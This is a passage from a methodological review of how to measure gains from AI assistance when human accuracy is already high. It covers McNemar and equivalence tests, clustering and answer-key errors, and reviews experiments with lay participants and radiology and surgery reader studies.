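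If the AI makes no difference, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way. The exact version of the test calculates how often chance alone would give a split at least as lopsided as the one observed. With no spoiled answers, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625, for five corrections and 0.031 for six. A reader who makes five errors therefore cannot show a significant gain on this test, even if the AI corrects all five. Someone who is right 95% of the time makes about five errors in 100 cases. A single spoiled answer raises the number of corrections needed from six to eight.

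The exact test is part of the problem because it is stricter than it needs to be. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with no true difference. The exact test gave false positives 2% of the time on average, although the threshold allowed 5%. They advise against ever using it and recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. The mid-p test's false positive rate never exceeded 5% in their scenarios. When no answers are spoiled, the mid-p test needs five corrections to reach significance (p = 0.031, compared with 0.0625 for four), only one fewer than the exact test.

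A study also needs more cases if the assistant spoils some right answers. Suppose someone is right 95% of the time, and an assistant corrects half of their errors without spoiling any right answers. By the standard large-sample formula, a paired study needs about 310 cases for 80% power. If the assistant also spoils 1% of right answers, the net gain falls from 2.5 percentage points to 1.55, and the study needs about 1,125 cases. Spoiled answers shrink the net gain and add disagreements in the wrong direction, so a modest harm rate can keep a study of ordinary size from detecting an improvement, even when the correction rate is high.

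### People and cases are not independent

The sample sizes so far assume independent decisions. In most experiments each person makes several decisions, and a careful person tends to get most of them right. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between people. If each person makes m decisions, all in the same arm, the number of decisions needed rises by a factor called the design effect:

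design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) planned for 250 clinicians to judge four patient descriptions each, and allowed for intraclass correlations from 0.1 to 0.4. With four decisions per clinician, the design effect is 1.3 at a correlation of 0.1 and 2.2 at 0.4. For a comparison between arms, the 1,000 decisions therefore carry about as much information as 769 independent decisions at the lower correlation and 455 at the higher one.

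Having each person judge more cases soon adds little information. At an intraclass correlation of 0.1, one person's decisions never provide more information than 10 independent decisions, however many cases that person judges. To detect a rise in accuracy from 95% to 97.5%, which halves the errors, an experiment would need 107 people per arm judging 50 cases each, or 172 per arm judging 10 each. The larger group would make only about a third as many decisions in total. If everyone works both with and without AI, differences in general skill largely cancel out, leaving mainly differences in how much each person gains from AI.

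Decisions also cluster by scan, because a hard scan is hard for everybody. A study in which 100 readers judge the same 10 scans has 1,000 decisions but only 10 scans. If the AI is wrong on 10% of scans overall, there is a 35% chance that it will be right on all 10 in the study. The readers would then have no chance to follow a wrong AI answer, and recruiting another 100 readers wouldn't change that.

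Mixed-effects logistic regression accounts for both kinds of clustering. In its simplest form the model is

log-odds of a right answer = β₀ + β₁ × AI + person + case

where "AI" is 1 with assistance and 0 without, "person" is how far someone's ability lies above or below average, and "case" is how easy the case is. A β₁ of 0.69 means that assistance doubles the odds. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008), in *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items*, introduced researchers in psychology and linguistics to models of this kind, in which people and cases vary separately. In an AI study, the experimenter should usually also let the effect of assistance vary between people and between cases, since a reader may gain from the AI on one scan and lose on the next.

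Switching to a logistic mixed model doesn't always change the conclusion. *Fixation versus periphery in visual awareness*, a study of perception, replaced its planned analysis with logistic mixed models after a reviewer pointed out that some conditions were close to the ceiling or floor, and the results stayed much the same. These models also give effects in odds, so a researcher advising a hospital still has to convert those effects into percentage points or numbers of patients.

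### Perfect scores and wrong answer keys

A reader who gets 50 out of 50 cases right may still have a true accuracy of about 94%. If the true error rate is e, the chance of no errors in n independent cases is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for e gives an upper limit of about 3/n, known as the rule of three. For 50 cases, the limit is 6%.

The textbook 95% confidence interval, which is the observed accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly for small samples near the ceiling. At 50 out of 50, the standard error is zero, so the interval implies complete certainty. At 48 out of 50, the interval runs from 90.6% to an impossible 101.4%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated scores of AI models, to which the same mathematics applies. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy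 92.5% of the time. Simple corrections for clustered questions also failed in small samples.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which never extends past 0% or 100%. For a score of 48 out of 50, the Wilson interval runs from 86.5% to 98.9%. A person with that score could have a true error rate anywhere from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 7, so the study barely establishes how much room there is for improvement.

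The answer key can also be wrong, even when it is a consensus of experts. Suppose the key is wrong on 2% of yes-or-no cases, regardless of whether the reader is right. A perfect reader would then score 98%. A reader whose true accuracy is 98% would score about 96%, and half of that reader's recorded errors would be errors in the key, which no assistant could correct.

These wrong labels hardly change the measured gain, but they make it harder to detect. A true improvement from 95% to 97.5% would be measured as an improvement from 93.2% to 95.6%. The gain shrinks only from 2.5 points to 2.4, but the scores are noisier, so the number of decisions needed per arm rises from 903 to 1,437. The problem is worse if the AI learned from labels with the same mistakes, because a reader who gives up a correct answer to follow the AI may appear to improve.

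### Showing that there is no meaningful difference

To support a claim of "no meaningful difference", a researcher must first set a margin, the smallest difference that would matter. An equivalence test examines whether the true difference lies within the margin in both directions. A non-inferiority test examines only whether the new condition is worse by more than the margin.

Suppose readers are right on 950 of 1,000 cases without AI. With AI, they correct 20 of their errors but change 15 right answers to wrong ones, for a net gain of 0.5 percentage points. If the cases are independent, the 95% confidence interval for that gain runs from −0.7 to +1.7 points. Equivalence tests at the 5% level use the 90% interval, which runs from −0.5 to +1.5 points.

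| Claim | What the data must show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI changes accuracy | 95% interval excludes zero | Not shown |
| AI is no more than 1 point worse | 95% interval stays above −1 | Shown |
| AI changes accuracy by less than 1 point | 90% interval stays within ±1 | Not shown |
| AI changes accuracy by less than 2 points | 90% interval stays within ±2 | Shown |

The result is therefore good enough for a hospital that wants an assistant to save time without lowering readers' accuracy by more than a point. It doesn't show that the assistant is useless, because the gain in accuracy could easily exceed a point.

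Equivalence margins that look strict can be very loose near the ceiling. With a 2-point margin at a 95% baseline, removing 40% of all errors counts as no meaningful difference. With a margin of more than 5 points, a large enough study would find a perfect assistant equivalent to none at all. Researchers would do better to decide first what share of errors matters and then convert it into points. This requires a larger study. If the assistant corrected wrong answers as often as it spoiled right ones, and the two together affected 3.5% of cases, showing equivalence within 1 point would take about 3,000 cases for 80% power.

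Bayes factors can also support a null result. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. For the 20 corrections and 15 spoiled answers, suppose the first hypothesis is that each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, and the second is that the chance of a correction could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. The data are 3.4 times as probable under the first hypothesis, which is modest evidence that the AI makes no difference.

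For a person who scores 48 out of 50 both times, with one error corrected and one right answer spoiled, the Bayes factor is only 1.5. If the person gets the same two cases wrong both times, it is exactly 1, so the data favour neither hypothesis. A p-value can't distinguish weak evidence from evidence of no effect. But the Bayes factor depends on the alternative hypothesis. If that hypothesis allowed only assistants that correct more answers than they spoil, the Bayes factor in the larger study would fall from 3.4 to about 2.1.

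### When a ceiling misleads the tests

These methods compare right and wrong answers well enough, but they can mislead a researcher who uses a bounded score to measure something else, such as skill or understanding. This problem was central to a well-known dispute in psychology. In 2008 Schnall reported that people who had just seen words about cleanliness judged moral transgressions less harshly. A replication found no difference. Schnall replied that the replication could not have shown one because so many people had given the harshest possible ratings.

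Šimkovic and Träuble (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods*, studied how ceilings affect common statistical methods. They simulated two groups of 50 scores with a fixed difference in the underlying trait, then moved both groups towards a limit of the scale. They ran 10,000 simulations for each setting, using six families of score distributions. Most of the simulations used floors, which are mirror images of ceilings.

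As the scores crowded together, most tests went from almost always detecting the difference to almost never detecting it. The methods differed in how soon they failed:

- The ordinary t-test, which compares averages, did as well as the alternatives on some distributions and much worse on others. Šimkovic and Träuble discourage its use on such data.
- A trimmed t-test, which discards the highest and lowest scores, was usually the worst. In one setting its detection rate was 61 percentage points below that of the best method.
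- Tests based on ranks held up fairly well. They did best on scores made up of a small number of right-or-wrong items, where a t-test on transformed scores fell as much as 25 points behind.
- Stretching out the ends of the scale before running a t-test worked best on some continuous scores, provided that the transformation suited the data.

The confidence intervals failed more dangerously with three of the six distributions. As the ceiling effect grew, the estimated difference shrank towards zero and the interval around it narrowed, so a researcher would have become increasingly confident of the wrong answer.

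The methods for supporting a null result had the same weakness. With those three distributions, equivalence tests on the raw scores showed the groups as equivalent near the limit, even though the underlying difference had not changed. With the other three, the chosen margins generally kept the tests from showing equivalence at all. The Bayesian t-test favoured "no difference" near the limit with every distribution, even after a transformation. Researchers who follow the usual advice to support a null result with a Bayes factor could therefore mistake a ceiling for real equality.

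The scores were almost equal in those simulations. If the score is what matters, as when a hospital counts correct diagnoses, "equivalent" may be the right conclusion, and it is wrong only as a claim about the underlying skill. The size of the gaps between tests depends heavily on the settings Šimkovic and Träuble chose, so a researcher can't use their results to estimate how much power a particular study has lost. They recommend finding out how the measure behaves near its limits and choosing a model to match.

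They also applied this approach to the cleanliness dispute. Using a model built for rating scales, they estimated the effect in Schnall's original data and then simulated how it would look with ratings as close to the ceiling as those in the replication. The effect remained clearly distinguishable from zero. A second model gave the same result for all but the most extreme of the six moral dilemmas. The replication's stronger ceiling effect is therefore very unlikely to be why it found no difference.

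## Controlled experiments with non-specialists

In a typical experiment on AI-assisted decisions, researchers recruit people online or from universities and give them a task with known right answers, such as deciding whether an email is fraudulent. They randomly assign AI advice either to some participants or to some of each participant's cases.

Some experimenters show participants the AI's advice together with the case. Others ask for an answer first, then show the advice and let participants revise, which lets the experimenters count how many wrong answers were corrected and how many right answers were changed to wrong ones. But answering first may also change how people use the advice, since they already have their own answer to weigh against the AI's.

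In many early experiments, the AI was far more accurate than the participants, who would have scored best by copying it. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues instead chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each had a fair chance of catching the other's mistakes. People with the AI outscored both people alone and the AI alone. Adding explanations of the AI's answers did not raise scores further, and it made people more likely to accept those answers whether they were right or wrong.

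In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees, as a possible cause of over-reliance. They gave people more time on cases where the AI was unsure. The extra time, combined with explanations, improved accuracy when the AI was both unsure and wrong.

Pairing people with an equally good AI is less informative when both are nearly always right. If each is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are unrelated, they disagree on only about 5 questions in 50. A short experiment then gives people few chances to use the AI well or badly, so experimenters have good reason to pick tasks on which people often make mistakes.

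### One AI and three baselines

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) comes closest to a controlled comparison of baselines. The researchers recruited 225 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept 209 after exclusions. Each person either spotted fake hotel reviews, sorted satellite images into ten classes, or sorted bird photographs into ten species.

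Within each task, a third of the people worked alone and a third saw the AI's answers. The remaining third saw the AI's answers and "behaviour descriptions", which are short warnings about the kinds of cases the AI does badly on, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

The researchers scripted the AI's answers so that every participant saw the same number of errors. In each set of 30 cases, the AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, 2 of 5 in one difficult group and 1 of 5 in another. That made it 73.3% accurate, but the researchers told participants it was 90% accurate.

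| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI and descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 56% | 73.3% | about 70%, a gain of 14 points (95% interval 6 to 22) |
| Satellite images | about 90% | 73.3% | no significant change |
| Birds | below 90% | 73.3% | above 73.3%, a gain of 8 points (95% interval 0 to 16) |

The gains are the midpoints of the intervals. Only the bird task showed synergy. Advice without descriptions did not significantly change overall accuracy on any of the three tasks.

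The descriptions had their clearest effect on two species of woodpecker that the AI usually confused. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people working alone, and the descriptions largely prevented that loss. On the fake reviews, the descriptions did not significantly improve accuracy on the cases they flagged. The gain came from the ordinary cases, where people followed the AI more.

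Overall accuracy was never significantly higher with descriptions than with the AI's answers alone, so the evidence that descriptions add anything to those answers is weak except for woodpeckers.

Cabrera and colleagues attribute the satellite result to the high baseline, which "left little room for improvement with a significantly less accurate AI". This combines two explanations, that people could improve by at most ten points and that the AI was about 17 points less accurate than they were. On the fake reviews, the AI was about 17 points more accurate than people. Because the AI was equally accurate in all three tasks, a higher baseline always meant a relatively worse AI, so the overall scores can't separate the two explanations.

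The 20 ordinary satellite images offer a better test because the AI was right on 95% of them. People who saw its answers scored about five points higher on these images than people working alone, with intervals of 0 to 9 points for plain advice and 1 to 10 for advice with descriptions. People with a high baseline could therefore still improve when the AI was good enough.

A five-point gain on 20 of 30 images raises the overall score by only 3.3 points. The study could easily have missed a gain that small, because with about 23 people per group, each judging 30 images, the minimum detectable effect is about four points even if every decision is independent.

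The AI's poor accuracy also mattered, because it meant the AI could help little with the other ten images. At a 90% baseline, assistance helps only if the correction rate is more than nine times the harm rate, which is hard to achieve when more than a quarter of the advice is wrong. Lack of headroom alone is the weakest explanation for the result. Testing that explanation properly would require keeping the satellite task and varying the AI's accuracy.

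### Right and wrong advice on easy cases

Unaided accuracy also varies between cases in the same experiment. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) showed 50 people with no training in diagnosing skin cancer 15 images of skin lesions, three of them cancerous. For each image, people answered "benign" or "cancer", saw the AI's answer and decided again. The AI was right on 12 of the 15 images (80%). People's accuracy rose from 53% to 67%, still below the AI's.

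At least 70% of people were right at first on five of the images:

| True diagnosis | AI's advice | Right before advice | Right after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | Right | 90% | 98% |
| Cancer | Wrong | 86% | 46% |
| Benign | Right | 82% | 92% |
| Benign | Right | 74% | 88% |
| Benign | Wrong | 74% | 32% |

On the first image, the AI's correct answer led all five people who had been wrong to switch to the right answer, while one person who had been right switched to the wrong one. On the second, the AI's wrong answer led 20 of the 43 people who had been right to change their minds. Advice could raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points on the first image but could lower it by as many as 86 on the second. If these two images were typical of easy cases, the AI would have to be right on more than five in six of them to raise overall accuracy.

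Across all 15 images, people switched to the AI's answer in 154 of the 289 cases where it disagreed with them and was right, and in 46 of the 86 cases where it disagreed and was wrong. Both rates are 53%, so people showed no ability to tell good advice from bad. Their accuracy improved because most of the advice was good. Their overall correction rate was 44% and their harm rate was 13%. At those rates, assistance stops helping anyone whose unaided accuracy is above about 77%.

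Estimating how often wrong advice overturns an answer most people had right takes more than one image, however many people judge it. A single image can show only that this is possible. The AI was wrong on only three images, and most people were also wrong on one of those.

The first two images, both cancers, may also have been harder than participants' accuracy on them suggests. Participants called 59% of cases cancer, though only 20% were. They were right on 79% of the cancers and 47% of the benign cases, so some of their early success came from calling cases cancer out of caution. People who are right for that reason may give up their answer more readily than an expert who can see why the lesion is cancerous. Participants' average confidence in their first answer on the second image was only 63 out of 100.

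### Faces, facts, emails and sparrows

Three newer sets of experiments collected many more decisions. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked people whether two photographs showed the same man. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) asked people to spot fraudulent emails in one study and to tell two species of sparrow apart in another.

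The table compares people who saw the AI's answer, or its stated probability in the fact-checking experiment, with people who saw no advice.

| Experiment | Participants | Accuracy alone | Gain in points (95% interval) | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokje and colleagues, faces | 94 | 92% | 1.9 (1.1 to 2.7) | 25% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, facts | 2,000 | 68.9% | 3.4 (2.4 to 4.4) | 11% |
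| Bogani and colleagues, emails | 363 | 76% | 5 (1 to 9) | 21% |
| Bogani and colleagues, sparrows | 342 | 73% | 6 (−1 to 13) | 22% |

The figures for faces are converted from an odds ratio of 1.36 (95% interval 1.18 to 1.58). The intervals for emails and sparrows are approximate, calculated from p-values not corrected for multiple comparisons.

The people matching faces had the highest unaided accuracy and gained the fewest points, but the AI removed a larger share of errors than in any other row. The tasks and AIs differ too much to show that more accurate people benefit more.

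### Face matching near the ceiling

Kokje and colleagues could detect a gain of about two points because they collected about 4,500 decisions per condition, with each of 94 participants judging 48 pairs of faces in each of four conditions. They could also compare each participant's accuracy across conditions. The 92% baseline is an estimate for a typical person and a typical pair. The plain average is lower because weak participants and hard pairs reduce it.

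In one condition, people worked alone. In the other three, they saw answers from the same face-recognition system, which was 92.7% accurate. The researchers said it was 95% accurate in one of these conditions and 70% accurate in another, and gave no figure in the third. People improved significantly when they were told 95% or given no figure. When they were told 70%, the gain narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.056). People's accuracy did not differ significantly between these three conditions, so the experiment doesn't show that hiding an AI's accuracy is better than stating it.

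On average, people with the AI did not outscore the AI alone. Thirty of the 94 participants beat the AI when working unaided, and 40 beat it when they had its answers but weren't told how accurate it was. The researchers report a ceiling effect among the best participants, so they couldn't test whether an AI helps people who are already excellent at matching faces.

Accuracy was 19.3 points lower on pairs where the AI was wrong than on pairs where it was right. The wrong advice came from the system's real mistakes, so some of the gap may arise because pairs that are hard for software are also hard for people. Only 14 of the 192 pairs had wrong advice.

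Two follow-up experiments, with 78 and 75 people, had no unaided condition, so they can't show whether the AI helped. The second added the AI's similarity score for the two faces. The score raised accuracy by about one point overall and helped only when the AI was right.

### Fact-checking and overconfidence

The experiment by Agarwal and colleagues had a minimum detectable effect of 1.4 points, much smaller than in most experiments on AI assistance. Each of the 2,000 participants judged eight statements under each of five policies and could search the web. The AI, GPT-4o, was 73.3% accurate by itself, and people who saw its probability for every statement were 72.3% accurate.

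A better policy was to let the AI decide whenever it was confident and send the remaining statements to people, who improved the results on those statements. Accuracy under this policy was 74.9% if people saw the AI's probability and 74.7% if they didn't, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.44).

People with the AI did worse than the AI alone on statements where the AI was confident, which means they gave its assessment too little weight relative to their own. According to a statistical model of how people revise their beliefs, correcting people's overconfidence in their own evidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their underuse of the AI's evidence would have raised it by 0.1. The researchers had not preregistered this analysis.

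The experiment also measured whether people look less carefully when they have an AI, a possibility that the overlap models leave out. Participants spent about 48 seconds per statement without the AI and about four seconds less with it, and they consulted outside sources less often when they had it. The estimated accuracy of their own evidence fell by only 0.1 points overall, but it fell by 2.7 points on statements that the AI confidently called false, where people had most reason to think the AI had settled the question.

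### Showing people how the AI reached its answer

Bogani and colleagues tested concept bottleneck models, which first detect features that a person can understand, such as a striped chest, and then base their answer on those features. Participants either worked alone, saw only the AI's answer, saw the answer with the detected features, or saw both and could change the features to update the answer. Everyone judged ten items, and the AI was right on eight.

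| | Alone | Answer only | Answer and features | Features people can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

The AI's answer alone improved accuracy significantly for emails but not for sparrows, where the estimated gain was slightly larger but less precise.

Showing people the features did not significantly raise their overall accuracy compared with showing them only the answer. It did help on emails that the AI got wrong, where accuracy was 68% with the features and 55% with only the answer.

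About a third of the people who could change the features never did. When the researchers excluded them from the sparrow study, accuracy in that condition rose to 86%, significantly above the 79% for people who saw only the answer. The people who changed the features may simply have been more diligent. Bogani and colleagues think this can't be the whole explanation, because the same exclusion made no difference for emails.

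They conclude that such models are more likely to help when people are unsure of the right answer. However, their two baselines were only three points apart, so the studies provide little evidence of how the benefit changes as people become more accurate. The researchers also chose difficult emails and two sparrow species that were hard to tell apart, "leaving room for AI support to improve performance". Using difficult tasks is a sensible way to compare kinds of AI support, but it removes the high baseline that a hospital or border agency may have.

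### Low stakes, chosen error rates and older AI

Participants in these experiments had little financial reason to be accurate. Cabrera and colleagues paid $2 for the task regardless of accuracy, and Bogani and colleagues offered a £5 bonus to the five most accurate people in each condition. The fact-checkers had a stronger incentive because they earned 35 cents for each correct answer and could win another $20 in a lottery. Kokje and colleagues cite early evidence that incentives reduce over-reliance, so low-stakes experiments may exaggerate how often people accept bad advice. Higher stakes might also make people more willing to defer to a system they could later blame, but none of these experiments tested that.

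Experimenters often set the AI's error rate themselves, and this choice can change how much the AI appears to help. In the sparrow study, when the AI was right, people who saw only its answer were correct 85% of the time, against 74% for people working alone on the same kind of item. The overall averages imply that when the AI was wrong, these figures were about 55% and 69%. With the AI right on eight items in ten, the net gain is about six points. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right on 19 items in 20, the gain would be about ten points, but a more reliable AI could make them less watchful.

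The AI systems are also old. Kokje and colleagues used a face-recognition model from 2015, and the fact-checking experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model when it ran in 2024. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, was 86.4% accurate by itself with web search, and Agarwal and colleagues predict that people shown its assessments would reach 83.0%. They did not rerun the experiment, but assumed that people would respond to a stated probability from the new model as they did to the same probability from the old one.

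The researchers checked 20 statements on which the new model disagreed with the answer key, and found that the key was wrong or ambiguous on 12 of them. As the AI improves, a larger share of its apparent mistakes will come from flaws in the key, and participants will be marked wrong for accepting some of its correct advice.

Results from non-specialists may not carry over to professionals. In the fact-checking experiment, people gave their own evidence 1.6 times the weight that an ideal reasoner would give to independent evidence, and gave the AI's evidence 0.8 times that weight. In an earlier study, radiologists' weights were 0.87 for their own evidence and 0.26 for the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it.

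## Reader studies with doctors

In a reader study, several clinicians judge the same set of cases with and without AI. The cases are usually stored scans with known diagnoses, so nobody's treatment depends on the answers, and one clinician can read hundreds of them.

### How the design works

The standard reader study uses a multi-reader, multi-case design, in which every reader judges every case twice, once with the AI and once without. Each reader is compared with themselves on the same scans, so differences in reader skill or scan difficulty can't favour either condition.

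When doctors read the same scans with and without AI, they may remember a scan from the first session or improve with practice. To reduce the effect of memory, researchers leave a gap of some weeks between sessions, called a washout. To offset the effect of practice, they balance the order of the two conditions. Yun, Choi and colleagues (2023) did both in *Deep learning based automatic detection algorithm for acute intracranial haemorrhage*. Nine doctors read 296 brain scans, half of them with AI and half without. Four to five weeks later, they read all the scans again in a new random order, this time using AI only for the other half. Any general improvement between sessions would therefore help the readings with and without AI about equally.

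Other studies control less carefully for practice. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From routine full-spine radiographs to decision-oriented Risser stratification*, had surgeons read every X-ray unaided first and with AI at least seven days later, so any benefit of practice is counted as a benefit of the AI. Siepmann, Huppertz and colleagues (2024), in *The virtual reference radiologist*, also put the unaided session first. They required no minimum gap between sessions, and the actual gap ranged from 0 to 18 days. In *Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis*, 111 radiologists read 50 X-rays unaided and then 50 different ones with AI. Their scores rose and their reading time fell by 41%, but practice or an easier second set could explain either change.

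Researchers also want their conclusions to hold for doctors and patients outside the study, so they have to treat both the readers and the cases as samples. If J readers each judge K cases in both conditions, the variance of the average gain is roughly

variance = σ²(readers)/J + σ²(cases)/K + σ²(rest)/(J × K)

The first σ² measures how much the benefit of AI varies between readers, the second how much it varies between cases, and the third the remaining variation. Adding scans shrinks the last two terms but not the first. For example, suppose the benefit varies between neuroradiologists with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Even with unlimited scans, a study of three neuroradiologists would have a 95% interval of about 2.5 points either side of the average, so it could not establish that neuroradiologists in general gain one point.

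An analysis that treats the readers as fixed gives a narrower confidence interval, but its conclusion applies only to those doctors. Jeong, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging*, used the Obuchowski–Rockette method, which can allow for the sampling of both readers and scans. It starts with a score for each reader in each condition, such as an AUC, and allows for correlation between the scores because everyone read the same scans. The five readers' AUCs rose by 0.08 on average, but individual gains ranged from 0.04 to 0.16, so five other readers could easily have had a different average gain.

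### Brain haemorrhage and the most accurate readers

Yun and colleagues tested an AI designed to detect bleeding on CT scans of the brain, which shows the doctor a map of suspicious areas and a probability. The nine readers were three physicians who were not radiologists, three radiologists, and three neuroradiologists, who specialize in the brain and nervous system. About half of the scans (146 of 296) showed bleeding.

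| Readers | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AI | Gain in points (95% interval) | Errors in 888 readings | Share of errors removed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-radiologists | 91.89% | 95.05% | 3.15 (0.86 to 5.45) | 72 → 44 | 39% (12 to 58) |
| Radiologists | 94.59% | 97.41% | 2.82 (1.00 to 4.63) | 48 → 23 | 52% (22 to 71) |
| Neuroradiologists | 97.64% | 98.65% | 1.01 (−0.24 to 2.27) | 21 → 12 | 43% (−15 to 72) |

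The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracies, and their intervals treat all readings as independent.

The gains were significant for the first two groups but not for the neuroradiologists (p = 0.11). The neuroradiologists' errors fell by 43%, slightly more than the non-radiologists' errors did, but the interval is wide and includes both a 15% increase and a 72% reduction. The lack of significance therefore does not show that the AI does nothing for specialists.

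Even in percentage points, the trial doesn't show that neuroradiologists benefit less than non-radiologists. Their gain was 2.1 points smaller, but the 95% interval for that difference includes zero (−0.5 to 4.8). Results can easily be significant in one group and not in another when the true effects are the same.

The trial was too small to show reliably whether AI helps neuroradiologists. A comparison of this size would detect a true gain of one percentage point only about a third of the time. Yun and colleagues chose the number of scans to detect a rise in sensitivity from 88.6% to 98.5%, but the neuroradiologists already caught 97.7% of haemorrhages unaided, so they could not have improved by that much.

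The AI alone was right on 95.6% of the scans, about two points less accurate than the unaided neuroradiologists. Yun and colleagues call the two comparable, but they compare the AI's AUC of 0.987 with the neuroradiologists' accuracy of 0.976, which is a different measure. Both groups of radiologists scored higher with the AI than they or the AI did alone, which is synergy if the differences are real.

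Two of the published scans show that AI help can both correct errors and cause them. One scan had a small bleed that six of the nine doctors missed when reading alone. All six found it with the AI's help, although the AI put the probability of a bleed at only 46%. On the other scan, three doctors reading alone mistook an artefact from the skull for a bleed. The AI put the probability at 66%, and with its help three more doctors, including a neuroradiologist, made the same mistake.

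The main analysis was a chi-square test, which treats every reading as if it came from a different doctor and a different scan. Yun and colleagues also ran a regression that allows for correlated readings, which raised the p-value for the overall gain in accuracy from below 0.0001 to 0.0075. The overall benefit for these readers therefore looks real, but the evidence about neuroradiologists consists of nine fewer errors among three people.

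Some of the 12 errors that the neuroradiologists made with AI may really be errors in the answer key. A panel of three other neuroradiologists wrote the key, and Yun and colleagues accept that the truth may be unknowable when there is very little blood.

### Fifty X-rays and 36 patients

Wang and colleagues tested an AI for assessing teenagers with scoliosis, a sideways curve of the spine. Surgeons look at the top of the hip bone on an X-ray to judge how much growth a patient has left, a method called Risser staging. In the study, three surgeons sorted 50 X-rays into immature and nearly mature groups.

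| Surgeon | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AI | p-value | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years' experience | 86% | 88% | 1.00 | 34.7 → 25.0 |
| 5 years' experience | 78% | 88% | 0.125 | 43.2 → 31.0 |
| 3 years' experience | 72% | 86% | 0.039 | 42.6 → 31.8 |

The second surgeon gained ten percentage points and eliminated almost half of their errors, but the improvement was not statistically significant. The McNemar p-value of 0.125 corresponds to six wrong answers corrected and one right answer made wrong. With only fifty cases, too few answers change to establish even a large improvement for one person.

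The most experienced surgeon gained only one correct answer with the AI's help. At 86% unaided accuracy, this surgeon still had seven errors to correct, so a ceiling effect doesn't explain the small gain. The AI was right on 87.5% of the full test set of 176 X-rays, and all three surgeons finished within two percentage points of that figure when they used it. Someone who starts at 86% has almost nothing to gain by copying an AI with that accuracy. A better AI, or one that made different mistakes, might have helped the senior surgeon more.

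All three surgeons read significantly faster with the AI (p < 0.001). A reading time carries more information than a right-or-wrong score, so 50 cases were enough to detect a saving of 10 to 12 seconds. The surgeons had all seen the same X-rays a week or more earlier, so it is unclear how much of the saving came from the AI.

In *Opportunistic Screening for Acute Vertebral Fractures* (Kim, Yoon and Cha, 2024), three radiologists looked for recent spinal fractures on 111 CT images from 36 patients. Their unaided AUCs were already high, at 0.991, 0.968 and 0.958, and the AI did not significantly change any of them. Accuracy rose significantly for only one reader, a trainee, from 92.8% to 98.2% (p = 0.04).

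The trainee had the highest AUC without the AI, and with it the AUC fell slightly, to 0.987, while accuracy rose. Without the AI, the trainee ranked the images almost perfectly from least to most suspicious but called 7 of the 45 fracture images normal. With the AI, that number fell to 2. The AI helped the trainee decide how suspicious an image had to be to count as a fracture, an improvement that a study reporting only AUCs would have missed.

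The finding that only the trainee improved also depends on the choice of test. The published figures imply that the trainee corrected six answers, a radiologist with 8 years' experience corrected three, and one with 23 years' experience corrected five, and that none of them changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Kim and colleagues report p = 0.07 for the most experienced reader, but the mid-p McNemar test, which Fagerland and colleagues recommend, gives p = 0.03.

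Neither p-value is very reliable. Several images came from each patient, so the images were not independent. The readers also knew their own earlier scores when they read with the AI, so they could revise their answers in the second session instead of reading the images afresh. That may be why no reader changed a right answer to a wrong one.

### What hard cases buy and cost

Researchers can avoid a ceiling effect by choosing cases that doctors often get wrong. Jeong and colleagues started with 3,986 patients who had MRI scans for a suspected stroke and picked 250 for their reader study. Of these, 130 had very small or very recent strokes, 40 had ordinary strokes and 80 had no stroke. The five readers were four trainees and a neuroradiologist.

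With AI, the readers' sensitivity rose from 74.6% to 90.6%, while their specificity fell from 88.8% to 84.0% (p = 0.05). The whole gain in sensitivity came from the hard cases, because all five readers caught all 40 ordinary strokes with or without AI. A study of only ordinary strokes would have found no benefit, even with more readers.

The hard cases made the benefit visible but also made it much larger than a hospital should expect. They made up 76% of the strokes in the reader study but only 26% of those among all the patients. If readers always catch the other strokes, the gain for a normal mix of patients is about 5 points, not 16.

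The hospital's own radiologists had even less room to improve. Unlike the readers in the study, radiologists in practice can see a patient's symptoms and history, and their routine reports had caught 98.4% of the strokes. The AI flagged 43 of the 54 strokes they had missed, so using it perfectly would have raised their sensitivity by just over one point, to 99.7%. That would still be valuable, because they would have found about four in five of the strokes they missed.

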